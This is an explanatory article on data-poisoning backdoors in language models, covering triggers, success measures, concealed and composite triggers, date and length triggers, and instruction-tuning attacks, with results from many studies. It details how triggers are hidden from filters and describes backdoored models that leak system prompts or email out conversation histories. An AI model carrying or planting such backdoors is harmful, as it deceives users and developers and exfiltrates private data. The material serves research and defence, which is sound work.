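# Backdoors planted in language models through poisoned data

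## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a language model. The model works normally until a particular feature appears in its input, then produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest kinds, in which models write ordinary prose until a certain short string appears and gibberish after it. The team had the models continue 300 passages of clean text, both with and without the string at the end. Anthropic, an AI company that was a partner in the work, published a sample in which the model continues the opening of a medical paper with fluent sentences about drug doses for patients with organ damage. With the string added to the same opening, the model produces unrelated words and symbols from several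 languages.

The string is the *trigger* and the gibberish is the *target output*. A *poisoned example* is a piece of data that the attacker altered to plant the behaviour, in this case a document in which random words follow the string. In other backdoors, the trigger can be a topic, a date or the length of a question, and the target output can be a wrong label, a refusal of a harmless request or compliance with a harmful one. Someone other than the attacker can also set off the backdoor. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, point out that an innocent user may write the trigger by accident, and that an attacker who hopes for this will choose short, common words.

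### What a backdoor is not

Data poisoning is a wider category that covers any tampering with training data that changes what a model learns. Much of the older work on it studied attacks that had no trigger and were meant to make the model perform worse overall. Such damage shows up as soon as somebody measures accuracy. A backdoor attacker instead wants the model's general performance to stay intact.

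A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model nobody has tampered with to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks and backdoors get confused because an attacker can plant a backdoor whose target output is compliance with harmful requests. The output is then the same as after a jailbreak, but the attacker created the weakness.

Prompt injection means smuggling instructions into the material that a model reads, such as a line in a web page telling an assistant to forward the user's mail. It exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions. A person who found the line would understand it, whereas a backdoor trigger can be meaningless to everyone except the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), accordingly lists backdoor poisoning and prompt injection as separate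 classes of attack on generative AI.

### Where a backdoor can sit

Developers build a chat model in stages, and an attacker who can tamper with the data for any stage may be able to plant a backdoor. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, most of it from the public web. The next stage, *instruction tuning*, is supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers often buy these pairs from outside contractors. In *preference training*, people or other models judge which of two responses is better. The developer either trains the model on those judgements directly or uses them to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses.

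*Reinforcement learning* is training in which the model makes its own attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high reward. It overlaps with preference training, since the reward can come from a reward model. Developers of reasoning models also use it as a later stage of its own, with rewards for a correct answer to a mathematics problem or for code that passes its tests. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors during pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. (*Fine-tuning* is the general word for further training of a model that has already gone through pretraining.)

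A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A *demonstration* is a worked example that the user or an application puts in the prompt for the model to imitate on the next question. Demonstrations change the model's behaviour only for that prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A backdoor can therefore be in a model's weights or in its prompt. Training on poisoned data puts it in the weights, so every copy of the model carries it, whatever the prompt. A backdoor planted through poisoned demonstrations lasts only as long as the prompt that contains them. The best-known example is BadChain, which places a backdoor in the prompt's worked examples.

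Researchers disagree on whether the prompt version should be called a backdoor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) count BadChain as a backdoor attack in *BackdoorLLM*, their benchmark of such attacks. Raghuram and colleagues use "backdoor" only for tampering with training data, and use "prompt Trojans" for prompts that direct a model to respond in a set way whenever a trigger appears. The wider usage usefully groups attacks with the same conditional structure, but it brings the prompt version close to prompt injection. The two still differ in that poisoned demonstrations work by example, whereas an injected instruction states outright what the model should do.

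### Notation and measures

Write the training set as

$$D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

A clean example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and a proper response. The attacker poisons it by turning it into $(x \oplus t,\; y^*)$, where $x \oplus t$ is the input with trigger $t$ added and $y^*$ is the target output. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker leaves the correct response unchanged. For a classifier, this means adding the trigger only to inputs whose true label is already the target. Every altered pair still looks right to a human checker, but the model learns to associate the trigger with the label. The *poisoning rate* is the share of examples in the dataset that are poisoned, $|D_{\text{poisoned}}| / |D|$. It depends on the size of the dataset as well as the number of poisoned examples, so 50 poisoned examples that make up a large share of a small dataset would be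 a negligible share of a big one.

For a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, Li and colleagues write the training of a backdoored model as a search for the weights that minimise the sum of two losses, where a loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x \oplus t), y^*)\right]$$

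The first term keeps the model useful and the second plants the behaviour. An attacker who runs the training can set the weight $\lambda$, but one who adds examples to someone else's dataset can vary only the content and number of those examples.

Three proportions describe how well the result works:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of inputs with the trigger that yield the target output.
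- **Clean accuracy** is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should.
- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally.

Suppose a tester runs 200 triggered prompts, 200 clean prompts and 200 near-trigger prompts. If 180 of the triggered prompts give the target output, ASR is 90%. If the model behaves normally on 196 of the clean prompts, clean accuracy is 98%. If it behaves normally on only 150 of the near-trigger prompts, near-trigger accuracy is 75%, so one near miss in four sets off the backdoor. This attack scores very well on the first two measures, but the backdoor is imprecise, so somebody is more likely to find it by accident.

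Testing with a wrong trigger is older than language-model backdoors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a pair of glasses as the trigger for a face recogniser and required that success "with a wrong key", such as a different pair, be 0%. Text models can also distinguish a full trigger from part of one fairly well. Raghuram and colleagues planted a three-word trigger in a small sentiment classifier and got an ASR of 99.23% with the whole phrase, against 20.94% when they inserted only one of its words. Some of that 20.94% is ordinary error, since a model they fine-tuned without poison gave the target label on 9.87% of inputs containing the full phrase.

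That last comparison matters because an ASR on its own can mislead. Li and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests when a one-word trigger was present. After poisoning, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct complied at nearly the same rate, 90.91% and 89.80%. Before poisoning, however, Llama had complied 15.79% of the time with the trigger present and Mistral 83.21%. The attack therefore accounts for most of Llama's figure but little of Mistral's, which mostly reflects weak safety training. The trigger still affected the poisoned Mistral, which complied with 57.92% of requests without it, but it had a larger effect on the poisoned Llama, which complied with 9.09% without it.

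ASR also depends on which inputs are counted. Raghuram and colleagues compute it only on inputs whose true label differs from the target. Otherwise, if half of the test reviews were already positive, a trigger for "positive" that had no effect would still score about 50%. Some target outputs, such as gibberish, have no natural yes-or-no criterion, so Souly and colleagues report the rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the words in a text are. The same "90% success" in two papers may therefore refer to different measurements.

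### Why ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor

An ordinary evaluation runs the model on a test set and counts the good answers. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the test set almost certainly lacks it, and the score estimates clean accuracy, which the attacker took care to preserve. Enlarging the test set hardly helps. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ candidates, and trying a million of them would cover only a billionth of the possibilities. An imprecise backdoor is easier to find because inputs close to the trigger also activate it. A common trigger is easier to find too. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, assume rare keywords because a word like "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated text and reveal the attack.

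*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) makes this blind spot part of its definition of the problem. The user sends a network out for training and accepts the result only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold $a^*$. The attacker must meet that threshold without access to the validation set, and must also make the network misbehave whenever the trigger is present.

### Early work, 2017 to 2020

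Gu and colleagues showed with image classifiers that both conditions are easy to meet together. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner of the image. They tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. They then trained a street-sign detector to read stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs, and it misread more than 90% of them. It also misread a photograph of a real stop sign on which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note. Part of the effect survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, where accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

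The attacker in those experiments controlled all of training. Chen and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add some images to it. Adding 57 poisoned photographs of people in purple sunglasses to a dataset of about 600,000 images gave an ASR above 90%. Five were enough when the trigger was one particular photograph of a face.

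Kurita and colleagues extended backdoor attacks to pretrained language models, which most users download and then fine-tune for their own task. An attacker can publish poisoned weights, but the victim's fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor. To make the backdoor more likely to survive, they penalised weights at which training for the backdoor and training for the victim's task push in opposite directions. Their measure, the "label flip rate", is ASR over inputs that do not already belong to the target class. On movie reviews, with the language model BERT, the attack flipped 100% of labels when the attacker had the victim's fine-tuning data, and clean accuracy stayed within a point of the unpoisoned model's 92.9%. The penalty was useful when the attacker had only a different set of reviews. In one such test, training on poisoned data gave a flip rate of 14.5% without the penalty and 99.8%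 with it.

All of these poisoned examples contained the trigger, which suggests an obvious defence: once somebody notices odd behaviour around a phrase, search the training data for that phrase. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found a way around it. They treated the choice of poison as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{D_{\text{poisoned}}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\left(D_{\text{adv}};\; \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poisoned}};\, \theta)\right)$$

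The inner problem is the victim's training. The outer problem measures how far the resulting model is from the attacker's goal on $D_{\text{adv}}$, a set of sentences that contain the trigger. Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every candidate, so the attack approximates the inner problem with a single training step. It replaces the words of each poisoned example one at a time until no part of the trigger remains.

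Concealing the trigger made the attack less effective. With 50 poisoned examples added to 67,439 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 0.07%, the concealed attack made a sentiment classifier label 49% of negative sentences containing a film title as positive. The success rate was 100% when the poisoned examples openly contained the title. Validation accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either case. Controlling free text was harder than flipping a label. After 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of a language model's continuations about a particular phone were negative.

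## How a model learns a trigger, and what can serve as one

When an attacker can only add examples to someone else's dataset, the developer's ordinary training weights every pair equally and minimises the sum of their losses. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired response, so the sum is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{(x \oplus t,\; y^*)\,\in\, D_{\text{poisoned}}} -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x \oplus t)$$

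The loss on a pair is zero when the model gives the desired response a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The number of poisoned pairs takes the place of the weight $\lambda$ in the earlier formula.

Minimising this sum yields conditional behaviour because no unconditional behaviour fits both parts of the data. Suppose there are 9,900 clean pairs and 100 poisoned ones. A model that ignored the trigger would have to give the target output the same probability on every input, and the best value for that probability is 1%, the target's share of the data. Even if the model otherwise predicted the clean responses perfectly, its total loss would be 100 × (−ln 0.01) + 9,900 × (−ln 0.99), or about 560. A model that uses the trigger can give the desired response a probability near 1 on both clean and poisoned pairs, which brings the loss close to zero.

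Training turns the first kind of model into the second through many small changes to the weights. A change that makes the target output more likely on every input lowers the loss on the 100 poisoned pairs but raises it on the 9,900 clean ones, so later steps reverse it. A change that makes the target more likely only when the trigger is present lowers the loss on the poisoned pairs without raising it on the clean ones, so it stays. Plenty of clean data therefore helps the attacker in one respect, because it keeps the model behaving normally when the trigger is absent, which hides the backdoor.

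### How common the trigger is in clean text

That argument assumed that no clean pair contains the trigger. Suppose instead that $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean examples contain it, and that the model gives the target output with probability $p$ whenever the trigger is present. The loss on those examples is $-n_p \ln p - n_c \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at

$$p = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}.$$

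This describes an idealised model that matches training frequencies exactly. With 250 poisoned examples and a trigger string found nowhere else, $p$ is 1. If the trigger is a phrase that also occurs in 2,500 clean examples, $p$ is 250/2,750, or about 9%. The attacker would need 22,500 poisoned examples to raise $p$ to 90%.

Real models depart from the rule. They also respond to the rest of the input, so they may distinguish poisoned uses of the phrase from clean ones, and they generalise to inputs that merely resemble the trigger. Training order can matter too, since later clean examples may weaken what the model learned from earlier poisoned ones. The formula also omits model size.

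*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentence structures as triggers for a BERT sentiment classifier and measured how a structure's frequency affected the attack. A structure found in 0.01% of the training sentences gave an attack success rate of 96.94%, while the most common structure tested, found in 32.16% of sentences, gave 88.90%. Clean accuracy was also lower with the common structure, at 86.64% against 90.35%, presumably because the poisoned examples taught the classifier to assign the target label to ordinary sentences of that form.

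The ASR falls, as the rule predicts, but by much less than the rule implies. The team's main tests on BERT poisoned 20% of a training set of 6,920 sentences. That gives about 1,380 poisoned examples and about 1,780 clean ones with the common structure, for a predicted success rate of 44%. If only negative sentences count against the trigger, and half of the 1,780 are negative, the prediction rises to about 61%. The gap is likely because machine paraphrases differ from human sentences in more than structure, which gives the model extra cues. The rule is still a decent guide to which triggers are harder to plant, though it predicts the ASR poorly.

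### Rare tokens and fixed phrases

Rare strings are the easiest triggers to learn, since almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the link between the string and the attacker's chosen output. Qi and colleagues used two such attacks as baselines, one inserting rare words at random places and the other inserting a fixed sentence. Both had a 100% success rate against BERT on all three tasks (sentiment, offensive language and news topics).

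Inserted words and sentences are fairly easy to detect. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which had been tampered with. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of poisoned sentences the annotators caught with the share of flagged sentences that were actually poisoned. A perfect score is 100. The annotators scored 72.50 on inserted words and 86.77 on inserted sentences. A simple automatic filter called ONION also worked fairly well. It deletes a word if the sentence becomes much more probable without it, and it cut the attack success rate of the rare-word attack on sentiment classification from 100% to 40.30%.

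A trigger phrase made of ordinary words looks less odd, but it is less exact because similar phrases can also activate the backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues trained their small sentiment classifier with the phrase at the end of reviews. At test time, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.23% to 67.87% when they moved the phrase to the start, and to 35.20% when they put it at a random position. Changing the words mattered less. In another phrase, replacing "honest" with "truthful" still gave an ASR of 99.67% on the same test set, although "candid" gave only 66.70% on restaurant and service reviews. This tolerance helps an attacker who wants to vary the wording, but it also makes the backdoor easier to find by accident. A defender who has the training data can look for words that are unusually frequent in one class.

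A phrase can also serve as a trigger in other positions. BadChain puts one in the user's question, and some attacks on instruction tuning use an entire instruction as the trigger.

### Syntax and style

A trigger can also be a sentence structure, with no particular word marking the poisoned sentences. To plant one, Qi and colleagues parsed the training set and counted how often each structure occurred. From twenty structures that a paraphrasing model could produce well, they chose the rarest, a subordinate clause followed by the main clause. They then had the paraphraser rewrite some training sentences in that form, discarded the clumsiest results and attached the target label to the rest.

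Against BERT, the attack had a success rate (ASR) of 98.18% on sentiment classification. ONION reduced this only to 98.02% because there was no outlying word to delete. Translating each input into Chinese and back reduced it to 91.64%. The most effective countermeasure was rewriting every input into a very common syntactic structure, which cut the ASR to 61.97% but also lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by 11.65 percentage points. A defender who did not already suspect a syntactic trigger would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy.

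Qi and colleagues needed high poisoning rates of 20% to 30%, though, and they suspect that an abstract feature takes more data to learn than a fixed string. An innocent writer can also produce the structure by chance.

Studies disagree about how well the rewriting hides the attack. In the annotation test above, people almost never picked out syntactic triggers, with an F1 of only 9.90. But in *BITE* (2022), which proposes a rival attack, human judges found syntactic poison more suspicious than either text rewritten in another style or the paper's own poison. On the paper's automatic measure of naturalness, syntactic poison scored 0.39 and style poison 0.79. Both results may be right, because Qi and colleagues compared syntactic poison with crudely inserted text, while *BITE* compared it with subtler methods. *BITE* suggests that long, complicated sentences are hard to force into one structure.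 Some of Qi and colleagues' own examples are awkward: "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter."

Style triggers work in a similar way. A style-transfer model rewrites the text to resemble, say, poetry or the Bible, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) cites an ASR above 90% for the original attack. Much of that success has nothing to do with a backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing*, gave the same triggered sentences to BERT classifiers trained with and without poison:

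| Trigger, sentiment task | ASR without poison | ASR with poison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Bible style | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Poetry style | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |

Turning a review into verse can make it so unlike the training data that any classifier misclassifies it. It can also change the meaning, in which case the "wrong" label is right. Shen and colleagues propose measuring a backdoor's strength by the difference in the last column. This is better than using the raw ASR, but the difference can't be large when the baseline is already near 80%. The poetry backdoor added 13.90 points, about two-thirds of the 20.55 still available. On a hate-speech dataset, the same style gave an ASR of 88.55% without poisoning and 90.04% with it, so poisoning added almost nothing.

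### Triggers that must occur together

An attacker can reduce accidental activations by requiring several features at once. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text it applies to. Because both words are common, each would make a poor trigger alone, but the combination in those two places is rare.

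Training on the complete trigger alone does not teach the model that it needs both parts. If every poisoned example contains $t_1$ and $t_2$, a model that responds to either one fits the data equally well. Huang and colleagues therefore add a third group of examples, $D_-$, which contain an incomplete trigger and keep the normal response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{D_{\text{clean}}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \sum_{D_+} -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x \oplus t_1 \oplus t_2) + \sum_{D_-} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x \oplus t_{\text{part}})$$

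A trigger with $n$ parts has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations to cover. For text, covering these was not enough, because the backdoor also activated when both words were in the wrong component of the prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore had to add examples with the two words misplaced.

The attack was precise when enough of the data was poisoned. On a dataset of short messages labelled by emotion, LLaMA-7B reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% when 3% of examples carried the complete trigger, and incomplete or misplaced triggers activated the backdoor at most 2.06% of the time. With too little poisoned data, the model also responded to part of the trigger. At 1%, another model, GPT-J-6B, had an ASR of 81.50%, and the instruction word alone activated the backdoor in 32.94% of cases. Halving the number of training examples with incomplete triggers at the 3% setting had a similar effect,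 with 35.11% false activations.

The attacker has to supply more than the 3%. The default settings also use five kinds of incomplete or misplaced trigger, each with as many examples as the complete one, which adds another 15%. This hardly matters to an attacker who controls the whole of training, as Huang and colleagues assume, but it would matter a good deal to someone slipping examples into another person's dataset. They also conclude that larger models need more poison, though the evidence is uneven. LLaMA-30B reached 96.53% at the 3% setting, 50.27% at 5% and 100% at 10%.

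Li and colleagues included a composite attack of this type in their benchmark, with a refusal as the target output. The extra condition made the attack somewhat less reliable than one with a single-token trigger. Across four chat models, the composite attack succeeded 82.15% to 89.63% of the time, compared with 91.50% to 94.50% for the single-token attack.

A search that tries one word at a time cannot find a composite trigger. ONION removed none of Huang and colleagues' instruction words and 12.10% of the words in the text. A second filter, which masks words that receive unusually high attention, left the attack success rate above 95%.

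### Topics and dates

The attacks described so far require someone to write the trigger into the input or rewrite the input to fit it, but a topic trigger requires neither. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes an attack that ties a hidden instruction to a subject, such as a named politician. When a user asks about that subject, the model answers as if the hidden instruction were at the end of the prompt. *Lethe* classes such attacks, along with syntactic ones, as "triggerless", but they still depend on a condition in the input, even though no token is inserted.

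In Li and colleagues' tests of VPI, an attack triggered by a topic, the attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the target output. It was between 90.89% and 98.99% on the four chat models when the target was a refusal, but ranged from 13.79% on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 81.68% on Llama-2-13B-Chat when the target was a change in the sentiment of free text. Without the trigger, the sentiment changed in at most 6.06% of answers. This last figure is a poor measure of precision because it does not isolate questions on neighbouring subjects, where false activations are most likely.

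A topic is also hard to reserve for poisoned examples, because a well-known one appears in plenty of clean data. Those clean examples counteract the poison, as the 2,500 clean occurrences did in the frequency example. They also make the poison harder to find, since a search of the training data for the topic returns mostly clean text, and someone has to notice that part of it is oddly slanted. But an auditor can think of a topic and test it, unlike a secret string.

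Dates differ from other triggers because they may determine when a backdoor becomes active. The simplest version puts the year in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested "2024" as a trigger for steering sentiment, but it hardly worked, with an attack success rate of 5.08% to 13.17%. They suggest that a number is too indistinct for a model to associate with a behaviour. Their other results make this unlikely as a general explanation, because the same type of trigger produced refusals in 93.33% of cases on Llama-2-13B-Chat and compliance with harmful requests in 78.91% to 92.93% across the four models. The poor result for sentiment seems to be at least partly due to the target output.

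If the trigger is a written year, a tester can type it in. An attacker could instead use events after the victim model's training cutoff as the trigger, with earlier news as the clean examples. The model would have to respond to unfamiliarity, or to other signs that a text is recent, because no list of future events exists when the attacker prepares the poison. Obscure or invented events from before the cutoff might therefore activate the backdoor by mistake. A developer who tested the model only on older material would not see the backdoor activate, and it could become active after release without further action by the attacker.

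### Input length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the number of tokens in the input as the trigger, rather than any particular words. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, process tokens in parallel, so they need a separate signal for each token's position to recover word order. That signal also gives the model information about length. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts that meet a length condition, with only the response changed. The condition can be a minimum, a range or an exact length.

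All three triggers worked when the target was a label in news classification. Qwen-3 and Phi-4 reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% with each trigger. Gemma-3-4B reached 96.88% with an exact length and 99.49% with a minimum length. An unpoisoned Gemma gave the target label to 25% of the triggered inputs. With the exact-length trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs was within 0.7 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average ASR of 91.43%.

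Since clean texts come in every length, some will contradict the poisoned examples. Wen and colleagues deliberately added such contradictory texts. Increasing their number from 20 to 100 lowered the attack success rate of the exact-length trigger from 96.88% to 78.12%, but that of the minimum-length trigger only from 97.96% to 94.90%. They attribute the difference to the range of lengths each trigger covers. Poisoned examples for the minimum-length trigger span many lengths and reinforce one another, whereas those for the exact-length trigger all share one length, so a few contradictory texts at that length can weaken what the model learns.

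Models learn a length trigger only approximately. In one test, a model was poisoned to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that users are not meant to see, at a threshold of 64 tokens. It revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, and in every case only from 67. The system prompts in this test were absent from the poisoned data, so the model had learned to copy whatever system prompt was in place. Adding clean examples just below the threshold made the boundary sharper but lowered the peak attack success rate.

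To find out which signal the backdoor relied on, Wen and colleagues changed the position numbers of short inputs without changing their words. Adding the same amount to every position left the rate of the target label at 24.2%. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. The backdoor therefore responds to the distance between tokens as the model represents it, not to their absolute positions or the input's actual length.

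If the trigger is a minimum conversation length, an ordinary user can set off the backdoor just by continuing to talk. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email out the conversation history through a tool call once the exchange grew long enough. The model leaked the history correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% above 700. However, only 32 trials were above 700 tokens, and the test for a correct leak compared only the first 30 tokens of the history. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

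Length can serve as one half of a composite trigger. In one experiment that combined it with a rare token, the model at first relied too much on the token and partly ignored the length, because the token is a much stronger signal. Adding clean examples near the boundary corrected this, much as Huang and colleagues' incomplete triggers had.

Further training weakened the backdoor without removing it. Wen and colleagues used a programming dataset to plant a backdoor that leaks the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model on clean news classification, which reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

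Filters that look for suspicious words do badly against a length trigger. ONION at its most aggressive left an attack success rate of 90.5%, and the small reduction came from deleting enough words to push some inputs under the length threshold. Defence research still relies on older types of trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, tests its method on rare tokens, fixed phrases and the syntactic trigger of Qi and colleagues. Yet length is among the easiest triggers to check for once somebody thinks of it, because a tester only has to run similar inputs at a range of lengths and look for a sudden change.

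### Triggers absent from the training data

If a trigger occurs in no training example, both counts in the frequency rule are zero, so the rule can't predict how the model will respond. Any response then comes from generalisation. In a modest example described earlier, synonyms activated the backdoor in Raghuram and colleagues' classifier, even though its poisoned examples contained only the original wording.

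In an *inductive* backdoor, the attacker deliberately leaves the trigger out of the training data. The training examples follow a pattern, and the trigger is a new case that fits it. Suppose a dataset contains questions dated 2001 to 2006, answered in one style for odd years and another for even years. A model that has learned the pattern will answer a question dated 2009 in the odd-year style. In a real attack, the model's response to the missing case would be the output the attacker wants.

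A trigger that never appears in the training data would be harder to defend against, because searching the data for it would find nothing. Each example might also look harmless when read alone. But the attacker would lose the direct control that poisoned pairs provide. Several patterns may fit the same examples, and the victim's training determines which one the model extends to the new case. An attacker without access to that model would have to test the attack on a similar one and hope that the two generalise alike.

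## Poisoned instruction data and the outputs it can produce

Between May and July 2023, four research groups showed that a small amount of poisoned instruction data could control what a model writes. Their simplest attack forces the model to output a single label, and their most general one makes it follow a hidden instruction whenever a chosen subject comes up. The groups tested models that are now several generations old, so their success rates don't show how well the attacks would work on current systems.

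### Why instruction tuning is exposed

Instruction-tuning datasets are small. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers have got good results from around 10,000 conversations, whereas pretraining can take trillions of tokens. A hundred poisoned examples would be 1% of a 10,000-conversation dataset.

Many of the examples also come from strangers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cite Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks that anyone could add to, and OpenAI's use of prompts that customers had typed into its website. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a paper on defences, still singles out human-annotated and open-source data as the route attackers can use to insert poisoned examples.

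Developers instruction-tune a model on hundreds of tasks so that it will follow instructions on tasks it has never seen. A link between a phrase and an output can spread to new tasks in the same way.

An attacker's options depend on which part of the data they supply. Raghuram and colleagues point out that a worker who writes only responses can poison only the responses. A worker who writes instructions for a company's own texts and labels can't change the labels, so they can only use clean-label poisoning.

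### A fixed label

Wan and colleagues tried to make a model's classifications shift in one direction whenever the input contained a chosen phrase. They assumed an attacker who could add 50 to 500 examples to a much larger training pool but could not see the model's weights. They attacked versions of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, that ranged from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they trained on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 examples each and added poisoned examples to five of them. They then tested the models on thirteen other classification tasks, inserting the phrase "James Bond" into texts whose correct label was negative, such as bad reviews and insults.

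With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the model labelled 92.8% of those texts positive without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack even made the model treat "this talentless actor" as a positive phrase. Almost all the experiments made phrases positive, although the paper's abstract describes giving them "negative polarity". The one negative version had a misclassification rate of 81%.

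The 92.8% comes from dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker takes negative texts and labels them positive. When every label had to be correct, 100 examples gave 55.6% and 400 gave 77.6%. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word shows why. Let $x_T$ be the number of times the trigger occurs in a text, $w_T$ the trigger's weight, and $p$ the probability that the classifier already gives to "positive". For an example labelled positive, the gradient of the loss is

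$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1 - p).$$

Training increases the trigger's weight $w_T$ in proportion to $x_T(1-p)$. For a glowing review with $p = 0.95$, the increase is proportional to 0.05 per occurrence of the trigger. For a scathing review with a flipped label and $p = 0.05$, it is proportional to 0.95, which is nineteen times as large. The classifier can already predict the glowing review's label from the other words, so it learns little from the trigger.

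Wan and colleagues used this reasoning to select their poisoned examples, with mixed results. Randomly chosen dirty-label examples did better than selected ones on held-out sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but worse on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). Longer training also made the attack more effective, raising the rate from 21.4% after two passes through the data to 92.8% after ten. The other three groups trained most of their models for three passes, so the 92.8% figure probably overstates how well the attack works.

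A second experiment tried to make models fail at any task, including translation and summarising. The team put poisoned examples in some of 756 training tasks and tested the models on 119 others. Training models to repeat the trigger phrase did the most damage, lowering scores by 39.3 points on average. Yet the poisoned models often did not repeat the phrase. They typically wrote a single character or stopped, and their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model. Many of these cases would count as failed attacks if success meant producing the target output.

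Spreading the poisoned examples across many tasks mattered more than adding more of them. Putting 756 poisoned examples in two tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points the unpoisoned model lost when the phrase was inserted. Dividing the same number among 36 tasks lowered scores by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, studied an attacker who can change the instructions but not the texts or labels. The trigger is a whole instruction, such as an unusual wording of the request to classify a review. The attacker wants the model to give the target label whenever that instruction appears, regardless of the text. They tested models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 2 and GPT-2 families.

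On FLAN-T5, the strongest version of the attack used a plausible instruction written by ChatGPT. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.31% on film reviews, 94.53% on hate speech, 88.49% on emotions in tweets and 99.12% on types of question. The emotion result is slightly below the "over 90%" given in the abstract for four datasets. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. The best attack that altered the texts instead of the instructions had an average ASR of 45.97%.

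Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the text that follows. That may be right, but their comparison puts text-based attacks at a disadvantage, and some of the gap might close with more poisoned data. Raghuram and colleagues, who describe Xu's attack as needing only 1% of the data, found that their own clean-label trigger in the text had an attack success rate of 9.97% at that rate and 90.91% at 5%. Raghuram and colleagues also object that nothing in Xu's request to ChatGPT ensures an inconspicuous instruction, so a human reviewer, or ChatGPT itself, might spot it.

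The instruction needed to be distinctive. Replacing one word of the normal instruction with a synonym gave an average attack success rate of 12.40%. Using an irrelevant sentence instead gave an average of 80.43%, although the rate was only 27.58% on emotions.

These backdoors transferred in two ways. A model poisoned on one dataset could give the attacker's label on 15 datasets it had not been trained on, even when the label made no sense as an answer to the new question. An instruction written for film reviews also worked as poison in the other three datasets, where it beat every text-based attack. In the second case, the attacker still has to poison each new dataset and saves only the work of writing another instruction.

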